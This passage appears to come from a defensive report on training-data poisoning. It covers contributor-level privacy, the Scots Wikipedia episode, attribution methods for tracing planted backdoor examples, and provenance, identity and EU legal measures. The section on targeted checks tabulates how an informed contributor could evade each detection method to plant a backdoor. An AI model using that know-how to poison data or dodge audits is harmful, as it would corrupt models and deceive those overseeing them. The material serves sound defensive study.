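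A smaller ε means a tighter limit, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, one contributor could raise the chance of a given outcome from 1% to at most about 2.7%. Some guarantees cover only adding or removing a contributor. Under those, replacing someone's data counts as two changes, so it could multiply the chance by up to e^(2ε) instead of e^ε.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways to get a contributor-level guarantee. The simpler one keeps at most a fixed number of records per person, then adds enough noise to cover that many. The other builds the limit into each training step:

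1. Pick a random group of contributors and a few records from each.
2. Calculate the average adjustment to the weights that each person's records call for.
3. Shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size.
4. Add the adjustments together, add random noise, divide by the number of people and update the model.

A prolific contributor gets no larger an adjustment in a step than anyone else. But protection weakens quickly if people work together. The guarantee for k colluders replaces e^ε with e^(kε), and δ grows too. Starting from a 1% chance, with ε = 1 and δ left out, the limits are:

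| Colluding contributors | Highest possible chance |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 5 | No useful limit |

One person with five accounts has the same effect as five colluders. Similarly, *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects one prompt used in reinforcement learning, so its guarantee is weaker for a person who contributes several prompts.

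*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same reasoning to calculate the minimum number of items an attacker must change. If the attacker wants to cut the average distance between the trained model and the desired one to a tenth, and δ = 0, this takes at least ln(10)/ε changes. That means at least three changes when ε is 1 and 24 when ε is 0.1. The paper's attacks did less damage than the theory allows, so the real protection may be stronger than the proof guarantees.

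More privacy doesn't always mean a stronger certificate. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, showed that a classifier's answer is safe against fewer than K malicious users, where, if δ is negligible,

K ≈ ln(A / B) / (2ε)

A and B are the model's average confidence in its first and second choices. If these are 90% and 5%, the answer is safe against two malicious users at ε = 0.5 and against 14 at ε = 0.1. But a smaller ε requires more noise. If that noise reduced the confidences to 40% and 30%, the answer would be safe against only one user at ε = 0.1. In experiments, Xie and colleagues found that a moderate amount of privacy gave the best certificates. These certificates apply to the average over many possible training runs, while a voting certificate applies to the particular models the developer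 trained.

### What the noise costs

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old model with 125 million weights, on Enron emails. They treated each sender as one contributor and kept at most ten emails from each. The model's perplexity on other emails was 19.5 without noise, 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1, which means its predictions became much worse. Limiting each sender's adjustment at every step gave similar results. On a set of book summaries, with each book as the protected unit, perplexity rose only from 25.6 without noise to 27.3 at ε = 1.

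The cap of ten would leave out 99.8% of the emails from the most prolific Enron sender, who had 5,049 in the training set. Emails also involve recipients, and Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, studied how to choose a subset of the data when each example may belong to several people and there is a limit on each person's examples. A simple method that adds examples greedily did about as well as more elaborate ones in most of their tests.

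VaultGemma gives an idea of how much this kind of protection reduces performance when applied in pretraining, although its guarantee doesn't cover whole contributors. The model answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while a similar-sized Gemma 3 model trained without this protection got 40%. *VaultGemma* puts the model's overall usefulness at about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Protecting whole contributors at the same ε would probably reduce performance further, because some of them own thousands of pages.

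The noise harms the model less as the number of contributors rises, because the amount added at each step stays the same while the developer divides it among more people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* notes that taking more records from each person in a step hardly affects ε, so a developer can use more of everyone's data without weakening the guarantee. But extra records can't replace extra people, and *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) suggests treating the number of users as the data budget, even if each user can supply unlimited text. A chatbot company with millions of users could therefore tolerate a much tighter limit than one that relies on a few hundred paid labellers.

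## Auditing a collection for dependence on one contributor

A developer that hasn't limited each contributor's effect can still check how much a collection depends on any one of them. The easiest thing to measure is how unevenly people contributed. If p_i is contributor i's share of the items, the effective number of contributors is

1 / Σ p_i²

The effective number of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares. If 52 contributors supply equal shares, the effective number is 52. If one supplies 49% and the other 51 supply 1% each, the sum is 0.49² + 51 × 0.01², or about 0.245, and the effective number is about four.

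The result is only as accurate as the list of contributors. If the person with 49% used 49 accounts, the same collection would seem to have 100 equal contributors. An overall figure can also hide a subject or language that one person dominates, so the number is worth calculating separately for each part of a collection.

### The Scots Wikipedia

In August 2020, a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written much of the Scots Wikipedia. Rivero (2020), in *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem*, described the articles as "English with a put-on Scottish accent". The teenager had spent years on them and apparently believed the Scots was genuine.

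Reports differ on how much of the encyclopedia this was. Rivero wrote that it was most, while a blog post called *Scots Wikipedia* puts it at 33% to 49%. One count found nearly 23,000 articles. The edition had about 55,000 two years earlier, which suggests a share of around 40%. At that share, the effective number of contributors can't be more than about six, however many other people took part.

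The effect on language technology is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Lameris and Stymne (2021), in *Whit's the Richt Pairt o Speech*, built a tool that labels Scots words as nouns, verbs and so on, using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent how words are used). Both sets of embeddings available for Scots came from the Scots Wikipedia, and nobody had checked their quality. The best version of the tool labelled only 67.4% of words correctly, and Lameris and Stymne name the embeddings as one possible cause. But they also had just 536 hand-labelled Scots words and punctuation marks to train on, and no embeddings from verified Scots for comparison. The embeddings they used came from a 2013 project, so they may have included only a small part of the teenager's work.

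The damage from bad articles can also go undetected. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist, told Rivero that developers often test language tools on Wikipedia text. A tool that had learned false Scots could therefore do well on a test written in false Scots.

Editors have since deleted most of the teenager's articles, but other editions have had similar problems. In 2020, the second-largest Wikipedia was in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and a single bot had written nearly all of it. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier, he began by deleting almost everything. Developers may lose little by leaving out poor articles. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) found that filtering Wikipedia for quality made training more efficient without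 hurting performance, especially in languages with little text.

### Datasets written by a few people

Paid writers can dominate a dataset in the same way. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) covers three datasets used to train and test language models. The effective numbers below are upper limits, calculated from the five largest shares in each dataset by assuming that everyone else contributed equally. For the last column, the researchers trained a model without the examples of five minor writers, tested it on those examples, and compared its accuracy with that on a random test of the same size. They did this for five different groups of writers.

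| Dataset | Writers | Share from the top five | Effective number of writers, at most | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 53% | 12 | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 70% | 10 | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | 22% | 67 | −5 to +3 points |

The 23-point drop comes from only about 44 questions, so its exact size is uncertain, but accuracy on OpenBookQA fell for all five groups.

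Some writers' questions may be harder or easier than others'. A model trained without any questions from OpenBookQA's most prolific writer, who wrote 24% of the dataset, did about as well on that writer's questions as on a random test. But when Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of a top writer's questions into the training data, keeping its size the same, accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. This happened for all five top writers in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The model was evidently learning the writers' habits as well as the subject, so a test with the same writers as the training data would overestimate its ability. The effect was marginal on MNLI, which is much larger and less dominated by a few people.

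Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. Recent research only sometimes follows this advice. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) and *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) both include tests on annotators absent from the training data. But in a competition on predicting how annotators disagree, every annotator in the test data also appeared in training, which the organisers acknowledge as a limitation in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025). *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) deliberately includes every annotator in the training data. That makes sense if the goal is to predict the judgments of annotators the model was trained on, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict anyone else's.

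Having the same authors in the training and test posts doesn't always raise a classifier's score much. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), it raised the score by only about 0.7 points, to 90%.

Separating writers also can't remove habits that they all learned from the same instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets and found that, on average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions followed one word pattern, as did about 61% of the examples that workers then wrote. In one dataset's instructions, every example question about how long events last began with "how long" or something similar, as did 88% of the finished questions on that topic. The person who writes the instructions may therefore skew a dataset more than any of its paid writers, and a list of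 contributors' shares won't show that influence.

### Removing one contributor and recomputing

A contributor's share measures how much they supplied, but not whether it changed the result. To check that, a curator can recompute the result with all of one contributor's data removed, and repeat this for each contributor. For example, if one model leads another by 55 votes to 45, and one voter cast ten votes, all for the leader, removing that voter leaves the models tied.

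This test takes little compute for rankings. If fitting the Bradley–Terry scores takes five seconds, checking 10,000 voters one at a time takes about 14 hours on one computer. Auditors can use influence functions to choose which voters to check first.

However, removing a contributor's data measures only the effect of what they did, and the same voter could have reversed the order by voting the other way. The test can also miss contributors when the data from either one is enough to cause the same harm. If two accounts each supply 250 poisoned documents and 250 are enough for a backdoor, removing either account leaves the backdoor in place, so both look harmless. A curator should therefore also test the effect of removing accounts that seem to be linked as a group.

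For a large language model, recomputing the result means training the model again. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitively expensive and notes that even approximate versions need hundreds of training runs. If only one supplier were responsible for a bad behaviour, a developer with 1,000 suppliers could remove half of them, retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared, and keep halving the list of possible sources. That would take about ten runs, which is feasible for a small model but still far too expensive for a frontier one.

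The effect of removing a contributor's data also varies between runs, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two harmful items. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but a developer who retrains once will probably notice only the first. A fair test therefore needs several runs with the contributor's data and several without.

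A removal test may even implicate the wrong contributor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a small set of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor alone could create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn to associate the bad behaviour with the trigger rather than with the task in general. If an honest contributor supplied those clean examples, removing them might stop the backdoor and make that contributor look guilty.

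### Tracing behaviour to training data

Data attribution methods estimate each training item's effect without retraining the model. Many use gradients to calculate how training on an item would adjust the model's weights, then compare that with the adjustment that would make a particular output more likely. Others compare the model's internal activity when it processes the item with its activity when it produces the output. Researchers test these methods by planting examples in a dataset and checking how highly each method ranks them.

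Methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training examples vary widely in accuracy. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted 250 backdoor examples in a fine-tuning set of 5,000 and trained three models with seven or eight billion weights on it. Their own method, RepT, ranks examples using the model's internal activity just before it answers and how that activity would have to change to produce the answer. More than 99% of its top 250 examples were planted. For seven gradient-based methods, the figure was 4% to 8%, while picking at random would give 5%.

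RepT started from outputs that showed the backdoor's effect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no such output to trace, so a real audit would be harder.

In a harder version of the task, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples with 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table gives results for a Llama model with eight billion weights and for a separate classifier for harmful text. A score of 1 means every unsafe example ranked above every safe one, and random ranking would score below 0.01.

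| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (gradients) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

A developer who deleted everything the attribution methods flagged would lose some of the examples that teach a model to refuse. The classifier was hardly affected, but it recognises only overtly harmful text, so it would probably miss a planted preference for one company's aircraft.

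Attribution can still be useful when someone has a specific complaint about a model. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most suspicious and retrained the model, which made it safer. Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a small fine-tuning set. Their method placed more than 60% of them in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS and the 20% expected from a random order. Someone reading that fifth would find most of the planted examples but miss up to 20.

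Methods also differ in what they measure. A later paper by Li, Zhao and colleagues, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), showed that removing an item and giving it extra weight can produce different rankings, even if both effects are calculated exactly. An auditor who wants to know what would happen without a contributor needs a method that estimates the effect of removal. Adding up the scores of that contributor's items may not be enough, because the items affect one another during training. *GRASP* (2026) makes this criticism of existing methods and proposes predicting the effect of removing a whole group of documents at once.

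Planted examples are also far more common in these tests than poison might be in a real collection. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned pretraining documents among 12,800 clean ones, or about 0.8%. (The paper gives 0.078%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted were a far smaller share of their largest model's training text.

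### Random reading and false alarms

Suppose a collection of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and staff read 10,000 documents at random. The chance that they come across even one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25%. For a 95% chance they would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take one person about 100 working years at a document a minute. They would also have to recognise a poisoned document when they saw it.

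Random samples are much better than other samples for measuring how much of a collection comes from one contributor. If a contributor supplied 10% of the documents, about 1,000 in a random sample of 10,000 would be theirs, and an auditor could count them if the records show who supplied each document.

Software can check every document, but in a large collection even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose, for example, that about 250 documents in a collection of 1 billion were poisoned. A check that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones. Reviewers would have to read about 40,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found.

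Real checks are usually less accurate than that. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) ranked the training data of summarisation models by estimated influence and found 87% to 89% of poisoned examples in the top 20%, and 71% to 73% in the top 10%. A few people could read the top 10% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set, which is 1,000 examples, in a week, but the top 10% of a billion documents is 100 million.

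Checking the documents a chatbot looks up to answer a question involves a similar trade-off. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports 88% detection with 13% false alarms when the system retrieved five documents. With ten documents, detection rose to 99%, but false alarms rose to 58%.

### Targeted checks and how to avoid them

Auditors can narrow the search by looking for signs that one party is behind many contributions. These checks also flag honest people, and someone who knows about the checks can often evade them.

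| Check | Honest behaviour it may flag | How an informed contributor could avoid it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-identical text from different accounts | Several people quoting the same press release | Have a chatbot reword each copy |
| Many contributions in a short time | A rush of interest after a news event | Spread them out; 250 documents in a year is about five a week |
| Labels that differ from everyone else's | An expert correcting a common mistake | Lie only where the vote is close or nobody else has rated |
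| Bad answers from the finished model | Ordinary mistakes by the model | Use a trigger that testers are unlikely to try |

The detector for fake GitHub stars, for example, ignored small purchases, so a buyer who knew its threshold could stay below it.

The last check in the table works better if the auditor has also read the training data. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a language model that does both. The auditor can look at individual examples, and other models split up the whole fine-tuning set, read it and give the auditor a summary. It then questions the model from before and after fine-tuning and compares the answers. If it notices a strange phrase in the data, it can add that phrase to harmful requests and see whether the fine-tuned model starts to obey them. This could expose a trigger that ordinary tests would miss, but a trigger made of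 common words would be harder to notice.

A contributor who wanted to avoid all four checks would need varied text, patience, a record of mostly honest labels and a trigger that looks ordinary. This is possible for someone who needs only a few hundred documents, but much harder for someone who needs hundreds of thousands, like the roughly 500,000 used for the most successful backdoor in AI agents.

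### Paying for data by its measured value

If a developer pays people according to how much their data improves a model, they have a reason to game the measurement. Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, adapts a method from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Imagine that contributors join one at a time, in every possible order. Contributor i's value is

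average over all orders of [V(S with i) − V(S)]

where S is the group that joined before i, and V is the score of a model trained on that group's data.

An exact calculation requires a separate model for every possible group of contributors. Twenty contributors form more than a million groups, so Li and colleagues consider the method infeasible for language models. A developer could use attribution scores instead, which take less computation, but payments would then depend on which attribution method the developer chose.

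Copied data can distort contributors' values even if the calculation is exact. Suppose Cara's data alone would raise a model's score by 10 points, Dev's alone would also raise it by 10, and both together would raise it by 15. Whoever joins first adds 10 points and the other adds 5, so each has a value of 7.5, the average over the two possible orders. Cara then opens a second account and uploads the same data again. The model gets no better, but Dev now joins first in only a third of the orders, so Dev's value falls to 6.7 and the combined value of Cara's two accounts rises to 8.3.

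| Cara's accounts | Cara's total value | Dev's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

Copying someone else's data pays even better. If Cara were the only honest contributor and a thief uploaded her data from nine accounts, each of the ten copies would be worth 1 point, and the thief would get 90% of the money.

Paying people by the removal test would stop this, but it would also leave Cara unpaid. Once there are two copies of her data, removing either one changes nothing, so both are worth zero under the test.

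Developers can delete duplicates before they calculate the payments, or treat all of one person's accounts as a single contributor, which would return Cara and Dev to 7.5 each. But a contributor could reword copies so that they aren't detected as duplicates, or use false identities to hide that several accounts belong to one person. Even if a developer recognises that two datasets are copies, the text alone may not show which contributor had the data first.

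## Provenance records, identity checks and legal duties

A curator needs provenance records to pay the right person for a dataset or to remove everything a dishonest supplier contributed. These records show where each item came from, who supplied it and whether it has changed since. Changes are the easiest of these to check because software can detect them without relying on anyone's claims.

### How a hash exposes a changed file

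To make the fingerprints that reveal an altered image, Carlini and colleagues recommended a cryptographic hash function called SHA-256. The smallest change to a file gives it a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The check has three steps:

1. While compiling the dataset, the curator downloads each image, calculates its hash and publishes the hash next to the link and caption.
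2. A developer later downloads the image from the same link and calculates its hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the developer discards the image.

Someone who buys an expired domain can still put any picture at the old address, but a developer who runs the check won't train on it.

The check also discards images that changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing or recompressing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for Conceptual Captions 3M, which dates from 2018. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would therefore lose 1.8 million usable images, or 62% of those still online. A buyer with $1,000 could have gained control of about 0.08% of the dataset, or 2,600 images, so the check discards about 700 images for each one that buyer could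 have replaced. The check may still be worthwhile, since some attacks have needed only 0.01% of a dataset, but the loss of images gives developers a reason to leave it off.

The curators of six datasets added hashes after the researchers' warning, but it is less clear how many developers check them. The download tool that includes the researchers' optional check made 75% of the requests they logged.

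### Giving moderators time to reverse an edit

Hashes don't help when a bad edit gets into an official Wikipedia snapshot, because any hash would be computed from that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggested two ways to give moderators more time.

The first is to copy articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the software will reach a given page. Moderators of the English edition take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If copying took 24 hours, a bad edit made at an arbitrary time would be live for about a tenth of that period, so roughly 90% of such edits would miss the snapshot. The other 10% is higher than the 6.5% success rate the researchers estimated for well-timed edits in the existing fixed order. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they leave it unclear how much random order would help.

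The second way is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversals that trusted moderators make in the meantime. About half of reversals happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's wait would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. The curator should accept only trusted moderators' changes, or somebody could use the waiting period to delete good material. The drawback is small, since each snapshot would be only one day older.

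Wikimedia hasn't announced either remedy, and both depend on somebody noticing the edit. Small editions have fewer moderators to notice bad edits, and a one-day delay wouldn't have kept out the false Scots that stayed on the Scots Wikipedia for years.

### Signed manifests and version histories

A list of hashes is useful only if nobody has altered it. A manifest lists every item in a dataset, with its hash and often its source and collection date. The curator can sign the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Replacing one image among five billion would change that image's hash and therefore the manifest, so the signature would no longer match.

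The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the change. Each change, even cropping an image, would become a new entry in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop the run and audit the data.

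Such a ledger would also have helped with Scale AI's records of which workers to trust. Anyone with the link could edit some of those records. The ledger might not have prevented a false entry, but it would have shown which key signed it.

Signing doesn't stop a dishonest curator from giving different developers different versions. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the manifests in a public log, like those for websites' security certificates, so that developers can confirm they all received the same one.

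Hugging Face keeps version histories with Git, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents and earlier versions. A developer who records this identifier can later check whether a copy of a dataset is the one a model was trained on. If there is also a record of who supplied each item, the developer can work out which models used data from a supplier who turns out to be dishonest.

### Missing and wrong records

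Dataset records are often incomplete or wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning and legal researchers, traced the origins and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets. In their 2023 audit, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets, and that more than 50% of the licences listed were wrong. A licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so records of who wrote each item are unlikely to be better.

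These errors spread because datasets often contain other datasets. If one curator leaves out a source, everyone who reuses the collection inherits the omission. The initiative built a tool that lets developers search its corrected records, but keeping them correct takes ongoing work by people who can read licences and follow citations.

Software can catch some omissions when a dataset has a machine-readable description. In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released a standard format for these descriptions called Croissant. A Croissant file describes a dataset's contents and licence, and can include the address and hash of each file. Software can then refuse a dataset if a field is empty. The NSA also recommends checking before training that such descriptions are complete and consistent. Neither check can detect an entry that is plausible but false.

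### A true record of a false statement

Provenance shows where something came from and whether it has changed, but not whether it is true. The NSA makes this point about content credentials, which are signed records that are attached to a media file and can list its origin and edits. If a company signs a false claim about a rival's aircraft, the signature stays valid as long as nobody changes the claim.

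The Scots Wikipedia had good provenance records. Its public edit history linked the teenager's changes to an account, which later helped people count and delete the bad articles. But the history couldn't show that the Scots was wrong, and for years nobody who could recognize the errors looked closely enough.

The NSA says buyers should strongly consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This certification has a similar gap, because a supplier who has never looked for poisoned documents could honestly sign it.

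Provenance records alone also can't show whether two sources are independent. Web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, so the NSA recommends relying on agreement between websites, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many of them. One operator with many domains can pass this check by posting the same pair on each domain.

### Checking who is behind an account

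Many defences against a single contributor, including caps on ratings and training methods that assign data by contributor, work only if the curator can tell when two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose someone needs 450 accounts to rig a leaderboard. The table compares four ways to make that harder, using an invented waiting period and fee.

| Check | What 450 accounts would require | Main cost to honest contributors |
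| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts must be 90 days old | Opening them early and waiting, or buying old ones | Newcomers can't take part for three months |
| $5 fee per account | $2,250 | Some people can't pay, and payments can reveal names |
| Verified credential, such as a university post | 450 genuine or forged credentials | Experts outside recognised institutions are left out |
| Proof of personhood | 450 cooperating people | People must trust an issuer with identity documents or body scans |

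The first two checks would barely slow a company that could gain millions from a higher rank. A fee may even deter honest volunteers more than it deters manipulators, since the volunteers have less to gain.

Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account on the same site, without revealing who that person is. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues describe credentials that give each site a different code for the same person. A site could then recognise someone who tried to open a second account, but two sites couldn't compare codes to track that person.

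Somebody still has to make sure each person gets only one credential. Government documents can be used to check this, but the World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. World, a company formerly called Worldcoin, scans people's irises instead. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data there.

Even a perfect identity check would not stop real people from selling the use of their accounts. A manipulator could pay 450 credential holders to vote as instructed, although this would cost more than creating false accounts and any one of the holders could expose the scheme. Identity checks also can't be added to the billions of web pages that already exist, and a rule that excluded anonymous text would lose a great deal of honest writing. Identity checks work better for paid labelling, test-writing and leaderboard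 voting, because the curator deals with contributors directly and can give trusted accounts more weight without excluding the others, as Tournesol does.

### Weighting data by verification and reputation

Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, proposed using information about contributors during training. Their method scores each training item from 0 to 1 on four things: whether it would adjust the model similarly to other items, whether anyone has verified it, its contributor's reputation, and how recent it is. The simplest version multiplies the four scores, and the developer trains on the 70% of items with the highest combined scores.

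The researchers suggest a verification score of 0.80 to 0.90 for peer-reviewed data and 0.20 to 0.30 for data that only the contributor vouches for. They suggest a reputation score of 0.30 to 0.50 for newcomers and 0.70 to 0.90 for established contributors. If the other two scores are equal, peer-reviewed data from an established contributor might get 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and data that only a newcomer vouches for 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, about a seventh as much.

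In the main test, a small neural network learned to classify 178 wines after the researchers had mislabelled 30% of the training items. It misclassified 26.0% of the test wines with no defence and 12.4% with Krum, an existing method that uses only the first of the four scores. Adding verification and reputation reduced the error rate to 4.6%. The gain was much smaller on the largest dataset, 32,561 census records, where a version that blends the scores instead of multiplying them cut the error rate from 17.7% to 17.3%.

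The researchers simulated the credentials in these tests, giving most of the bad contributors low scores. The results therefore show how much accurate credentials could help, but not how accurate real ones are. In the wine test, the multiplied scores helped only if verification and reputation correlated at about 0.5 or higher with the true quality of the data. With random credentials, the error rose to 21.4%, well above Krum's.

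Faked credentials were also harmful. When attackers obtained high verification and reputation scores, the blended version's error was 20.5%, compared with 9.3% for Krum. Zahn and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that ignores credentials and falls back to Krum if they don't agree well enough with the first score. They say this version never does worse than the best available baseline, but their own results and rules suggest two exceptions:

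- Krum isn't always a safe fallback. On a dataset of 20,000 forest plots, its error was 34.1%, compared with 29.3% for no defence at all.
- If every contributor's credentials look good, the method assumes there are no bad contributors and trains on everything. Attackers could cause this by all faking their credentials in a collection where the honest contributors also score well. Training on everything gave an error of 29.1% in the test with faked credentials.

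Judging contributors by all their data can work much better than judging each item alone. In a simulation with ten contributors, four of them malicious, where false labels were easy to confuse with true ones, judging single items cut the error by about 17%, while judging whole contributors cut it by about 88%. This is a good reason to record who supplied each item, provided that malicious contributors can't return under new names.

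That assumption matters for the researchers' untested proposal to help newcomers, which would keep a newcomer's reputation score from falling below 0.4 for the first ten contributions. Someone with 25 accounts could then submit 250 documents without any account losing that protection.

### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act's rules on data quality and poisoning cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The current data rules, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, require companies to manage training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's purpose, with attention to where the data came from and how people labelled it. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the Commission's summary omits.

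According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's protections to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate its training data (data poisoning). The paragraph also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It isn't obvious how that phrase applies to a paid labeller, who is authorised to submit ratings but not to sabotage them.

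Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would help companies comply, and the European Commission argued that companies needed more time. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Commission must also write guidelines on applying Article 15, which may clarify what counts as "appropriate."

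*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, also created a second way to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, will count as meeting them if it satisfies certain conditions in that law.

A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra isn't a high-risk system in itself, but its developer has separate duties, which include publishing a summary of the content used for training. These duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026, although Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* notes that models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. In the Commission's template for the summary, developers list the top 10% of scraped web domains, measured by how much content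 they took from each. That list could reveal heavy reliance on one large website, but not a person who posted 250 documents on other people's sites or an operator who spread text thinly across thousands of domains.

### Voluntary guidance, and the gap for benchmarks

The *AI Data Security* guidance doesn't bind anyone. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. A buyer could still bind a supplier to the guidance's recommendations by writing them into a contract.

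The NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled datasets properly should not use them until better systems for establishing trust exist. Souly and colleagues found later in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor however much clean data surrounded them, which undermines the guidance's suggestion to add clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. A backdoor may also cause no visible change in a model's performance until somebody uses the trigger, so it could be missed by organisations watching for abrupt changes, which the guidance considers more likely than gradual ones to mean an attack.

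*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, is also voluntary and states that it has no force of law. It gives developers and regulators shared names for kinds of poisoning, such as attacks that degrade a whole model, attacks on particular outputs, and backdoors. Its index of attacks has no entry for rigging a leaderboard or corrupting a test's answer key.

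| Text | Whom it binds | What it says about tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Sets quality rules for the data used to test those systems |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Same | Requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy; tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks |
| AI Act, summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Nothing about the quality of public benchmarks |
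| *AI Data Security* | Nobody | Recommends keeping training and evaluation data separate |
| NIST's taxonomy | Nobody | No category for manipulating tests or leaderboards |

Article 10 could affect public benchmarks indirectly. A company that tested a high-risk system on one would be responsible for the quality of the benchmark's data, but the benchmark's makers would not. None of these texts requires the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam to publish an error rate, or Arena to disclose how many variants of a model a developer tested before choosing one to release.
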